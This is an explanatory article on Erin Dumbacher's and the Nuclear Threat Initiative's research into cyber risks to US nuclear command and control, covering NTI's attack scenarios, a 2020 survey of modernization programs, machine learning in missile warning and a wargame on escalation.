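# Erin Dumbacher on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications

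## Dumbacher, NTI and the four ways a cyberattack could reach nuclear weapons

Erin D. Dumbacher is an American researcher on technology and nuclear weapons policy. Much of her work concerns how running nuclear control systems on software affects confidence in the weapons. In 2010 she studied international and cyber security on a Fulbright fellowship in Tallinn, Estonia, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's staff biography, *Erin Dumbacher*. Her master's thesis applied arms control models to cyber issues, she said in the Council on Foreign Relations' interview *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* (2025). In 2017 she joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. She first ran its index ranking countries on nuclear security, then moved to cyber threats and new technology. She later worked briefly at In-Q-Tel,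 an investment organization with seed money from the US intelligence community, before going to the Pentagon in 2024 as a visiting fellow. She advised senior leaders there on budgets for nuclear weapons and space systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile, *Erin D. Dumbacher*. In 2025 she became a senior fellow at the Council, a think tank and publisher.

### From a warning to an order

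Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack and carry a leader's orders to nuclear forces. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

If a country fires missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missiles and add to the satellite data, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for such attacks, and to other command centers. If the warning looks real, the president joins an emergency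 conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. Only the president can authorize nuclear use, and the advisers must then pass on the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

To give the order, the president uses a suitcase that holds communications equipment and a codebook, and proves his or her identity with codes kept on a separate card. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, and an official generally verifies that it came from the president, according to Brookings (2020). That check does not cover whether the warning behind the order was true. A coded message then goes to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines by land line, satellite and, if need be, aircraft. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so the whole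 sequence has to be completed within that time.

NC3 has to meet what planners call the always/never requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a proper order, whatever the conditions, and nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate a weapon without one, by accident or on purpose. These two requirements conflict, because an extra lock that makes misuse harder also makes a legitimate launch slower. Strategic Command tries to measure the "always" half as the probability that crews receive a valid order and complete every step needed to carry it out. But it keeps that figure separate from its reliability figure for the weapons, so the odds that the whole chain would work are unknown, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

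### The study group and the Defense Science Board

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) came to this subject through a review of how new technologies affect nuclear security. Page Stoutland, then NTI's vice president for scientific and technical affairs, recalled in *NTI at 20* that cyber threats rose to the top of the list. In 2016 NTI convened a Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Study Group of former officials, retired military leaders and academics. Its members included a former commander of Strategic Command and Scott Sagan of Stanford, who had written the standard critique of how the military handles nuclear false alarms. The group met in September 2016 to decide whether the threat was real enough to pursue, and again in June 2017 to work through four scenarios.

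Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) wrote the resulting report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*. Dumbacher was not an author, but they thank her, among others, for significant contributions to the project and list her as a group member and NTI program officer. Membership did not imply agreement with every point, so the report does not show which of its judgments she shared.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer sort the danger into three risks. A leader might miscalculate and launch because of false or missing information. Someone might use a weapon without authority. Or governments might lose confidence that their weapons would work, which would weaken deterrence and with it strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis. They acknowledge that all three risks are older than computer networks, but argue that cyberattacks make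 them worse because such attacks are fast, hard to see and hard to trace.

They rely heavily on an earlier study for the Pentagon, the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board, a committee of independent advisers, spent 18 months on it and concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Some of its evidence came from exercises in which small Pentagon teams played the enemy, using attack tools anyone could download. The teams typically did so much damage that the organizers had to restart the exercise without the cyber intrusion.

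The board was more guarded about nuclear forces. Nobody had assessed most of the nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers, a class it limited to a few states such as the United States, China and Russia. It wanted an assessment at once, but it still expected deterrence to hold, because those states have a great deal to lose and because it thought the United States could trace an attack on that scale. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer conclude from the study that the government can no longer assure that nuclear weapons systems will always operate as designed. That is reasonable for untested systems, but the board had not found a nuclear system that failed. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy called NC3 "assured and effective", but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer treat that verdict as valid, at best, only for the time when officials gave it.

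The group considered its four scenarios plausible and representative of the most significant threats. It put no probabilities on them.

### A false warning

In the first scenario, tensions with Russia are at their highest since the Cold War. In the middle of the night, screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles. The president and his aides know that someone may have spoofed the warning system by feeding it false data, but they cannot find out in time. They can launch a counterattack, or wait and perhaps lose a large part of the US arsenal.

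The pressure to launch quickly comes from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos and have to launch quickly to survive a first strike. No one can recall them after launch. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say an attacker could cause a false warning by tampering with infrared sensors before delivery or by planting false alerts in the computers that pass warnings along. They think the most likely culprit is a terrorist group or another third party. A state planning a real attack would have more use for blinding the warning system so that its missiles go undetected.

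The main precedent is a false alarm in June 1980, described in declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A NORAD computer regularly sent other command centers a count of missiles launched, normally a row of zeros. On 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers, received warnings of 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200. It sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Commanders went no further because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual. The error came back on 6 June. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests.

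Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that the military recognized the error in the minutes left before the president would have had to order retaliation, which makes the incident sound more dangerous than the documents suggest. An incident on 9 November 1979 had been more serious. Software simulating a Soviet attack got onto NORAD's live displays. Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff, later recounted that Carter's national security adviser was one minute from telephoning the president when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches.

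These were malfunctions, not attacks. They show that false data inside the network can reach commanders' screens and set real forces in motion, but not whether an outsider could put the data there. They also suggest that spoofing an attack would be harder than it looks, because both times the sensors contradicted the display, and a successful spoof would have to make several independent sources agree. Sensors can also be wrong, as in 1983, when a Soviet system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missiles. Brown assured Carter that the people reading the data would always stop a false alarm in time. Sagan replied that officials might have been jumpier if the same alarm had come during a serious confrontation with Moscow. An attacker could deliberately wait for such a confrontation.

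### Broken communications

In the second scenario, Russian commanders receive a warning of incoming missiles during a political crisis. The warning looks unlikely, and they know that hackers have been trying to get into their systems. They try to ask their American counterparts whether the attack is real, but the lines are down.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer use this story to illustrate several ways communications could break down. An attacker could cut off political leaders from the military commanders who carry out their orders, operators from the weapons, or one government from another. An attacker who meant only to hamper conventional forces could also disrupt a link that nuclear forces share. Leaders would then lose information or the means to act on it. They may launch because they have misread the situation and cannot resolve it by talking. Or they may stop believing that an order to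 retaliate would get through, which weakens deterrence even if nobody launches anything.

The closest real case occurred on 23 October 2010, when a launch control center at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say in one place that the outage lasted nearly an hour and in another that it lasted 45 minutes. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, gives the official figure as nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman said that a control center had apparently tried to communicate in the wrong time slot and that there was no sign of malicious intent. A Defense Department spokesman attributed the outage to a failed computer component, the Associated Press (2010) reported.

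This was also a malfunction, and its effects were limited. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, since an airborne control center could have taken over. The incident is better evidence of lost information than of a lost ability to launch. For most of an hour, the crews could not verify the state of 50 nuclear missiles, and security forces then needed several hours to inspect the sites. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that a cyberattack could have had the same effect, but they don't describe how an attacker would get into the system.

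Their other examples did involve hostile software, but in civilian systems. In 2015 attackers flooded the customer telephone lines of a Ukrainian power company during an attack on the grid, so that news of the outage could not get through. In 2003 the Slammer worm shut down a safety display at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours. Both show that attackers can readily cut people off from information on ordinary networks. It is unclear how far this applies to NC3, which has backups and separate military links.

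### A compromised supply chain

The third scenario concerns the weapons and their delivery systems. An adversary gets past a manufacturer's background checks and inserts malicious code into digital components during assembly. The code then lies dormant, perhaps until the height of a crisis.

The code could do harm even if it never ran. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the more likely and most dangerous case is that someone discovers it during a crisis. Leaders would not know who had planted it or why, whether other weapons carried it, or whether another attack was coming. Even a credible false claim to have planted such code could have this effect. In the extreme case, which they call the least likely, an enemy might feel emboldened to strike, or American leaders might feel they had to use their weapons before losing them.

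Of the four scenarios, this one has the most direct precedent for its method, though not for its target. According to the Defense Science Board, Soviet intelligence began altering electric typewriters in US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad in the late 1970s, modifying 16 of them to transmit every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off. The board also reported that counterfeit parts were widespread in military systems. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that many key weapon components come from secure factories, but they would not assume that NC3 parts are equally protected.

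### Defeated weapon security

The fourth scenario takes place in a European country that hosts American nuclear weapons. During political unrest, the security systems at the base go down and commanders briefly lose control of the storage site. Weeks later they discover that at least one weapon is missing.

Here the cyberattack targets the computers that control locks, alarms and access, and it only assists a physical theft. The danger is unauthorized use, with no false warning or presidential decision involved. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also considered a forged launch order sent through a compromised command system. They judged it less credible than the other scenarios but thought the risk might grow.

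Their evidence is the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016. Power was cut to Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons. US aircraft could not fly, and the Turkish authorities detained the base commander on suspicion of taking part in the coup. They cite no cyber element in these events, so the case for the scenario combines two separate facts, that bases holding nuclear weapons can fall into disorder and that hackers have defeated access controls elsewhere.

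### Attacks since 2018

When Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote, no one had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. A brief search of later reporting found none on a weapon or on NC3, but found break-ins at organizations that maintain the weapons or make parts for them. Intruders got into the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads, in 2020 and again in 2025. The 2020 breach reached only the business network, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Royal Australian Air Force attributes an attack on the agency to China. In 2025 hackers also entered the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for the weapons. They reportedly got no further than office IT and took nothing classified, according to The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*. The breach is still close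 to the third scenario because the plant is part of the supply chain.

UNITED24 Media reported that in 2026 a Ukrainian group published part of a set of documents it had collected in 2024, some of them about a project linked to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. These deal with tests of early warning modules, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Hackers Obtained Data on Russia’s Nuclear Forces Development and Testing Systems*. If the documents are genuine, this was espionage. Knowing how a warning system's parts are tested might help someone deceive it, but neither outlet reports any interference with the system.

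## The 2020 survey of 46 US nuclear modernization programs

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer had asked how a cyberattack might reach nuclear weapons in general. In a later NTI report, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) reviewed public documents to find out how much of the planned new US arsenal would depend on digital technology.

The United States was starting its first major nuclear upgrade since the 1980s. It planned to replace its missile submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, refurbish its warheads and rebuild much of NC3. Dumbacher and Stoutland accept that the old equipment must be replaced and that the replacements will be digital, but they doubt that the government will properly secure the new parts before they enter service.

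### How they counted

They used only unclassified information, most of it from the budget requests of the Air Force, Navy, Space Force and Department of Energy for fiscal years 2020 and 2021. For each program they recorded its stage of development, any cybersecurity rules specific to it, and whether officials planned new digital parts, automation or machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). They also drew on audit reports, official statements, contractors' announcements and 17 interviews that NTI held with defense, cyber and nuclear experts in the spring and summer of 2020.

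Of the 46 programs, 41 were getting new or upgraded digital parts, and 11 were getting automation or machine learning.

| | Automation or machine learning | New digital parts |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 5 of 8 (63%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Space Force | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Air Force | 4 of 25 (16%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Department of Energy | none of 7 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| All programs | 11 of 46 (24%) | 41 of 46 (89%) |

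These upgrades vary widely. Bombers get new monitors and data links that let crews change targets in flight, while satellites get faster transmission and better encryption. The automation also varies, from a switch that moves Minuteman III missile sites to backup power, to machine learning that sorts early-warning data. Dumbacher and Stoutland found no plan to let a computer decide whether to launch.

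They also sorted 38 Defense Department programs by budget category. None was still in research. Eight were at the prototype stage, nine in system development, two in management support and 19 in "operational system development". Dumbacher's solo article *U.S. Nuclear Modernization* (2021) counts 21 programs in the latter phases, which matches the total for the last two categories. That count makes the new weapons sound closer to completion than they were, because the last category includes upgrades to equipment already in service. The new submarine, land-based missile, bomber and cruise missile were only due to finish the prototype stage by the end of 2020.

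The survey is best read as a rough count of budget lines. Dumbacher and Stoutland warn that many NC3 upgrades do not appear in it as separate programs. This gap is large, because they also cite an estimate that more than 150 existing NC3 systems need either major modernization or new connections to other equipment. Energy Department documents were scarcer, since the national laboratories do much of that department's work, so the 57 percent figure may be too low. The service figures add up to 39 Defense Department programs, but Dumbacher and Stoutland sorted only 38 by phase and do not explain the difference. In her article, Dumbacher writes that almost 90 percent of "weapons systems" will gain digital components, but the survey counted programs, and one weapon can involve more than one program.

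Above all, a count of digital parts does not measure vulnerability. Better encryption on a satellite counts as a digital upgrade but makes the satellite harder to attack. The network that carries launch orders to the forces entered service in 1963 and until recently ran on a 1970s IBM computer with floppy disks. In 2019 the Air Force replaced the disks, which were already digital, with what it called "highly secure" solid-state storage. Whether this made the network safer depends on who makes the new storage, how crews load data onto it and what else it connects to, details that budget requests rarely include.

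### Why security comes late

The count shows that nearly everything is changing at once. Dumbacher and Stoutland argue that this is dangerous, citing how the Pentagon buys weapons.

Once a contractor has settled on a design that meets officials' requirements for a weapon, every change takes time and money. Dumbacher and Stoutland write that the Pentagon historically treated cybersecurity as an add-on or an afterthought. Its rules for building security in from the start were still new in 2020, when many of the nuclear programs were well advanced. At least four of the 46 programs relied on department-wide cybersecurity measures and described none of their own in public documents. Officials in charge of the new early-warning satellites planned to take most of the satellites' software from older programs.

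Managers have little reason to reopen a design. They have to meet ambitious targets for cost and schedule, and many of them trained in hardware or military operations, not software. Dumbacher and Stoutland cite a RAND study of the Air Force's nuclear programs in which managers feared being "laughed out of the room" if they asked for more money or expertise. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, notes that Strategic Command has a say in what NC3 needs, but the Air Force and Navy buy the equipment, and most of their missions are not nuclear. He expects the services to settle many small decisions in favor of their non-nuclear missions.

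That leaves the Pentagon to fix flaws as they turn up, an approach Dumbacher and Stoutland call "whack-a-mole". A patch removes a known flaw, but it cannot show that there are no others or that nobody has already used the flaw to plant malicious code. People can accept that uncertainty in most computer systems, but Dumbacher and Stoutland argue that unresolved doubts about the software in nuclear weapons could weaken the confidence that deterrence depends on, even without an attack.

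Their main evidence is a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It found that Pentagon testers had used fairly simple tools to take control of weapons still in development, mostly unnoticed. The officials running those programs had believed the weapons were secure. Lin notes that GAO thought the testers had found only a fraction of the flaws, partly because they had not tested every weapon or imitated the full range of threats from a sophisticated attacker.

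But the audit covered weapons in general, and Dumbacher and Stoutland have much less evidence about nuclear ones. In one of the few test results they cite, testers found a cybersecurity vulnerability in one component of the new B61-12 bomb's tail kit, and thought they could reduce or remove it without much time or money. The services were also spending more on the problem. The Air Force asked for nearly $70 million for the cyber resilience of its weapons in fiscal year 2021, roughly 80 percent more than the year before. Dumbacher and Stoutland explain convincingly why security tends to come late, but they do not show that any particular nuclear weapon is insecure.

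### The B61-12 capacitor

The B61-12, a refurbished gravity bomb that replaces four older versions, is also their most detailed example of trouble with suppliers. Its tail kit can guide it to its target if the aircraft has a digital connection to the bomb. Aircraft with an analog connection will drop it unguided.

The B61-12 and a modified version of the W88, a submarine missile warhead, both contained a commercial capacitor, a component that stores electric charge and costs about $5. It had worked in every system test, but the National Nuclear Security Administration was not confident that it would still work in 20 or 30 years. The problem delayed the B61-12 by almost two years and added as much as $700 million to that program's cost alone, according to GAO figures that Dumbacher and Stoutland cite. They blame the reliance on off-the-shelf parts, which do not get the rigorous review that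 the national laboratories give the microelectronics they develop themselves.

The problem with the capacitor was a quality failure, not tampering. Officials caught it before the bomb entered service, so one could equally call it a success for the people checking the parts.

The capacitor case is only limited evidence about sabotage. A cheap commercial part got into two nuclear weapons at once and passed every system test even though it might not last, which is what a saboteur would want. But the case does not show that a saboteur could learn which batch was going into a bomb, alter it and get it past inspection. A capacitor would also be a poor target because it holds no code. An enemy could perhaps make it wear out early but could not switch it off at a chosen moment. Chips and software would be better targets. Lin points to the electronics that trigger the steps of a nuclear explosion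 in a precisely timed order. Someone could introduce a flaw there at any point between the making of the components and the assembly of the weapon.

The case is better evidence of how much disruption a doubt can cause. A known fault in a known part delayed the bomb by almost two years, in peacetime and with no enemy involved. In NTI's supply-chain scenario, the doubt arises during a crisis, when leaders might have only hours.

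### Weapons that are not online

US nuclear weapons are not on the internet, so a skeptic could fairly say that most of these dangers are remote. Lin is not a skeptic, but he gives the best grounds for this objection. He accepts the view of many senior military leaders that the cyber threat to today's NC3 is "fairly minimal", and he attributes this to the system's wiring. It still runs largely over fixed point-to-point lines, with few links to other military or civilian networks. Even the newer components connect to this old layout, so an attacker who knew of a flaw in one of them would still have trouble reaching it.

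The skeptic can point to other defenses. Much of the equipment is proprietary or obsolete, so an attacker would struggle to get a copy to practice on. A faked attack would have to fool both the satellites and the radars. Operators have had decades to find and correct faults. Because of their age, the weapons themselves generally contain little vulnerable information technology, National Nuclear Security Administration officials told GAO, according to HSToday. An attacker would therefore have to get into several closed systems unnoticed, and there is no public record of anyone getting into even one unnoticed.

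But keeping a system offline blocks only one route of attack. Someone who alters a chip at the factory does not need a connection to the finished weapon. Isolation still helps, since planted code that cannot receive a signal has to act on a timer or a preset condition. An employee with a security clearance can also bring in malicious code, deliberately or by accident, because offline computers still need new programs and data. Lin writes that carelessness often lets attackers reach isolated systems. He also distrusts official assurances that two networks are separate, since specialists often find that they are not. The same doubt applies to officials' claim that the 2020 breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration was confined to business networks.

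The secrecy of proprietary software can hinder inspectors as well as attackers. GAO found that testers sometimes could not examine a weapon thoroughly because they had no access to the company's code.

Nuclear forces also depend on services that the military does not own, such as the electricity grid. This is the weakest part of the reply, because missile sites have backup power and a blackout would not launch a missile. But the aging equipment at Minuteman III sites sometimes switches between main and backup power by mistake, which wears it out, so the Air Force planned the new automated switch. Dumbacher and Stoutland rate that upgrade as low risk because a failure could strain the equipment but would not affect the launch controls.

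The bigger problem for the skeptic is that the United States is replacing the system the objection describes. In 2014 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that the military was moving from hardwired lines to a network based on internet protocols. Such a network can stay off the public internet, but it has many more paths between its parts. According to HSToday, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration expect weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 to contain more information technology than today's.

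Lin thinks complexity will add at least as much risk as the new connections. Each new function needs more code and more links between components, which creates more places for flaws and makes them harder to find. He suggests that designers first define the minimum that nuclear operations require. He doubts that this includes sending new targets to bombers in flight, which Dumbacher and Stoutland list among the planned upgrades. A new system also lacks the old one's record of faults found and fixed, so Lin wants the two to run side by side for an extended period while operators check the new system's output against the old one's.

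Lin does not cite the NTI report but reaches much the same conclusion, that the risks are poorly understood and that parts of the modernization will probably make them worse. His agreement adds some weight to the argument. But he too reasons mainly from experience with other computer systems, and acknowledges that the nuclear programs' managers may already be making the right compromises.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

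Security has not caught up much since then, at least for weapons in general. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covered 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, most of them not nuclear. Fewer of the major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones than in 2025. Of 19 programs on a fast track meant to take no more than five years, only four had completed the assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. Staffing has also become a problem. Of the 48 programs GAO asked about it, 40 reported difficulties such as staff cuts or trouble hiring.

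In 2021 GAO found that the programs it examined were doing or planning more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier programs had. It also stressed that the Pentagon has to write its security requirements into contracts, and quoted the department's guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

Suppliers now face stricter rules too. Dumbacher complained in 2021 that the Pentagon had long trusted contractors to manage their own cyber risks. She cited the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates, as a sign of how hard it is to defend systems that depend on many suppliers. The Pentagon had set up a program in 2020 to certify that its suppliers meet cybersecurity requirements. It simplified the program in 2024 after complaints about its complexity, according to GAO.

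Of the nuclear programs, the new land-based missile, now called Sentinel, has strayed furthest from the 2020 plans. Dumbacher and Stoutland expected it to start replacing Minuteman III in 2028. In 2024 its costs rose so much that the Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). Officials told GAO they aimed to restart development in December 2026 and field the missile in the early 2030s. By early 2026 the contractor had written only about 18 percent of the software, barely more than in late 2024, because the team had gone back to work on the requirements. GAO also found that the program had no approved cybersecurity strategy more than five years after development first began.

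That looks like the lag Dumbacher and Stoutland described, but the setback also gives the Air Force a second chance to put security into the requirements while the software design is still open. Officials say they are doing so. According to GAO, Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The United States would then rely for longer on an older system that is isolated but has worn-out parts.

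The new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, is much further along. As of January 2026 the program had 12 of its 14 planned software releases. Its cybersecurity tests have run late, though officials told GAO that this had not affected cost or schedule. They plan the final cybersecurity assessment for September 2027, long after the last software release is due and in the same year as the decision to start production. If that assessment reveals a serious flaw, the Air Force will have to fix it in a nearly finished missile.

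Much less is public about NC3, although the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Pentagon will spend $154 billion to maintain and modernize it from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. In testimony to Congress for the Air Force, Gebara (2026) described replacing delivery systems and NC3 as a single effort and listed adversaries' advances in cyber capabilities among the reasons for it.

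Congress requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year. After the first assessment, Congress also demanded a plan to fix the problems, which Lin takes as a possible sign that the results were worrying. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of how well the department is reducing cyber risks in high-risk NC3 systems, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026). The 2020 survey covered these systems least.

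## Machine learning in early warning and the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems

Two of the NC3 plans that Dumbacher and Stoutland describe raise problems that tighter cybersecurity alone would not solve. One would use machine learning to sort data from missile-warning satellites. The other would link nuclear command networks with conventional ones.

### FORGE

The United States is replacing the infrared satellites that detect missile launches, and a new ground system called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) will process their data. Under the 2020 plan, FORGE would analyze the data with machine learning and send warnings faster than the old system, in which people did part of the analysis by hand. It would also accept data from other sensors. An executive at Raytheon, which built the basic software, compared the system to a smartphone for which the Air Force,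 universities and small companies could write applications.

The main expected benefit of machine learning in early warning is that it would give the president and his advisers more time to judge whether a warning is real. Dumbacher and Stoutland take this benefit seriously and accept that machine learning could make warnings more reliable in general. But the extra time helps only if officials can use it to check the warning, which is difficult if they don't know how the software arrived at it.

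The risks come from how such software learns. Programmers give it many examples instead of a description of a missile launch, and it adjusts its calculations until it sorts the examples correctly. It may then fail in conditions the examples did not cover. An enemy can also mislead it, sometimes with only small changes to the input data. Even specialists often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. In her 2021 article, Dumbacher warned that a false alarm could be catastrophic if nobody understood why it had occurred.

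In the false alarm of June 1980, commanders held back because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual. When a single program combines the data from all the sensors, officers can check a warning against the sensors only if they can still see each one's data separately.

The Air Force hoped to launch the first of the new satellites by 2025 and to have them all in orbit by 2029. GAO called the schedule "highly aggressive" and warned that the ground system might not be ready for the first satellite. These plans do not show how much of the analysis FORGE's software does today. People probably still did some of it in late 2025, because Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, urged that efforts to confirm a launch from satellite or radar data "remain only partially automated".

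### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate warning system has trouble with events as rare as a nuclear attack. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 1 signal in 100,000 is a real attack, and that the system catches 99.9 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless signals. Out of 100,000 signals, it will almost certainly catch the one attack. It will also flag about 100 of the 99,999 harmless ones. An alarm is therefore real only about 1 percent of the time:

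0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 99.999) ≈ 0.01

A second sensor can greatly improve these odds. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would wrongly confirm 0.1 percent of the 100 false alarms, or 0.1 of an alarm on average, so when both sensors report an attack, the alarm is real about 91 percent of the time. Requiring both reports also raises the chance of missing an attack from 0.1 percent to about 0.2 percent, because either sensor can fail to report it.

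This works only if the sensors are independent. If the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first one's false alarms, ten false alarms would remain, and an alarm from both would be real only about 9 percent of the time. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so sunlight on clouds that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not cause one on a radar. But if the same software processes both data streams, one fault in it, or one successful intrusion, could make both appear to show an attack.

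NTI returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report based on interviews with 32 experts. Dumbacher was not an author. The report lists better warning among the main opportunities that AI offers, because AI can quickly interpret large amounts of sensor data and pick out anomalies. To guard against errors, Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct models vote on each warning. An extra model, like a second sensor, helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and models trained on the same data may well do so.

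Shared data is a real possibility because so little data exists. Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of examples of a launch, but nobody has an example of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning artificial records of such attacks. One expert NTI interviewed stressed how carefully developers would have to create and check this data. More capable AI does not remove the difficulty, since the synthetic attacks would still depend on someone's assumptions about what a real one would look like.

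### Backup power, early warning and the "dead hand"

Dumbacher and Stoutland consider some uses of automation more dangerous than others. In a diagram of five uses, they put automatic switches for backup power at the low-risk end. The other four are tools for buying and maintaining equipment, nuclear planning systems, cyber defense and early warning. They single out cyber defense and early warning as areas where advanced machine learning could add risk. The diagram illustrates their judgment rather than measured risk, but the reasoning is sound because a faulty warning could reach the president.

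The most extreme form of automation would be a "dead hand", a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Writers in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* had debated whether the United States needed one. Dumbacher replied in the same magazine that the 2020 survey had found no such plans. A survey of public documents cannot rule out a secret program, but officials' statements also suggested that there were no such plans. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, had called nuclear command and control the one area where he would pause before adding AI. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that budget requests nevertheless included machine learning for some NC3 systems.

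Software can influence a nuclear decision without making it. Strategic Command's planning network produces targeting options and displays the likely effects of nuclear and conventional strikes. People seem to remain in control of the network, but Dumbacher and Stoutland call it "right in the decision-making process". The Pentagon had also sought software to generate courses of action automatically, but had not awarded the contracts by 2020.

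Governments have since made the ban on a dead hand more explicit. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites this as evidence of a growing international consensus. However, the agreement covers only the launch decision, so it would still be met if a president ordered a launch because software had misread the sensor data. Shaw and colleagues report the same concern among NTI's advisers, that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" when technology can corrupt the information that person relies on.

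### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The Pentagon also wants to connect the networks of all its services, so that data from any sensor can quickly reach any commander who needs it. This plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), covers nuclear as well as conventional information. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described NC3 and JADC2 as "intertwined" because NC3 would operate in parts of JADC2.

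Connecting nuclear and conventional systems increases entanglement, the sharing of systems between nuclear and conventional missions. China might, for example, attack an American communications satellite during a conventional war to slow down American air strikes. If the satellite also carries nuclear orders, Washington may conclude that China is preparing a nuclear attack, though China may not have known about the satellite's second role. This could happen even if neither side wanted a nuclear war. An American attack on Russian or Chinese systems could be misread in the same way, because all three countries' command systems serve both missions.

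A cyberattack makes the attacker's purpose harder to judge. Software planted to spy on a conventional network can look much like software meant to disable it. If nuclear systems share that network, the software may also be close to them.

Dumbacher and Stoutland do not argue that the military should end all sharing between nuclear and conventional systems. Nearly half of the programs they surveyed would support both kinds of weapons, and separate systems cost more. Shared sensors also give commanders more information, and putting military equipment on commercial satellites could make it harder for an enemy to destroy the whole warning system. In her own article, Dumbacher conceded that some entanglement "may prove inevitable" and that blurring the line between missions can be "a feature as well as a risk". A state may hope that an enemy will leave its conventional networks alone for fear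 of touching the nuclear ones.

This concession weakens the case against JADC2, since some links may be worth the risk, and Dumbacher does not offer a way to decide which. She also cites American military leaders who no longer expected adversaries to respect the distinction between conventional and nuclear forces. If they are right, entanglement will deter fewer attacks than its defenders hope, and the risk of misreading an attack will remain.

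### From intrusion to escalation

Much of the concern about cyberattacks on NC3 rests on the assumption that leaders who learn an enemy can disable their nuclear weapons may feel they have to use them first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested this assumption in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and 71 percent were American.

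Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor took over a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a secret way into the enemy's NC3. The second learned that the enemy had a way into theirs. The third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. According to the instructions, such an attack would probably succeed and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

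| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none |
| Neither | 28% | none |

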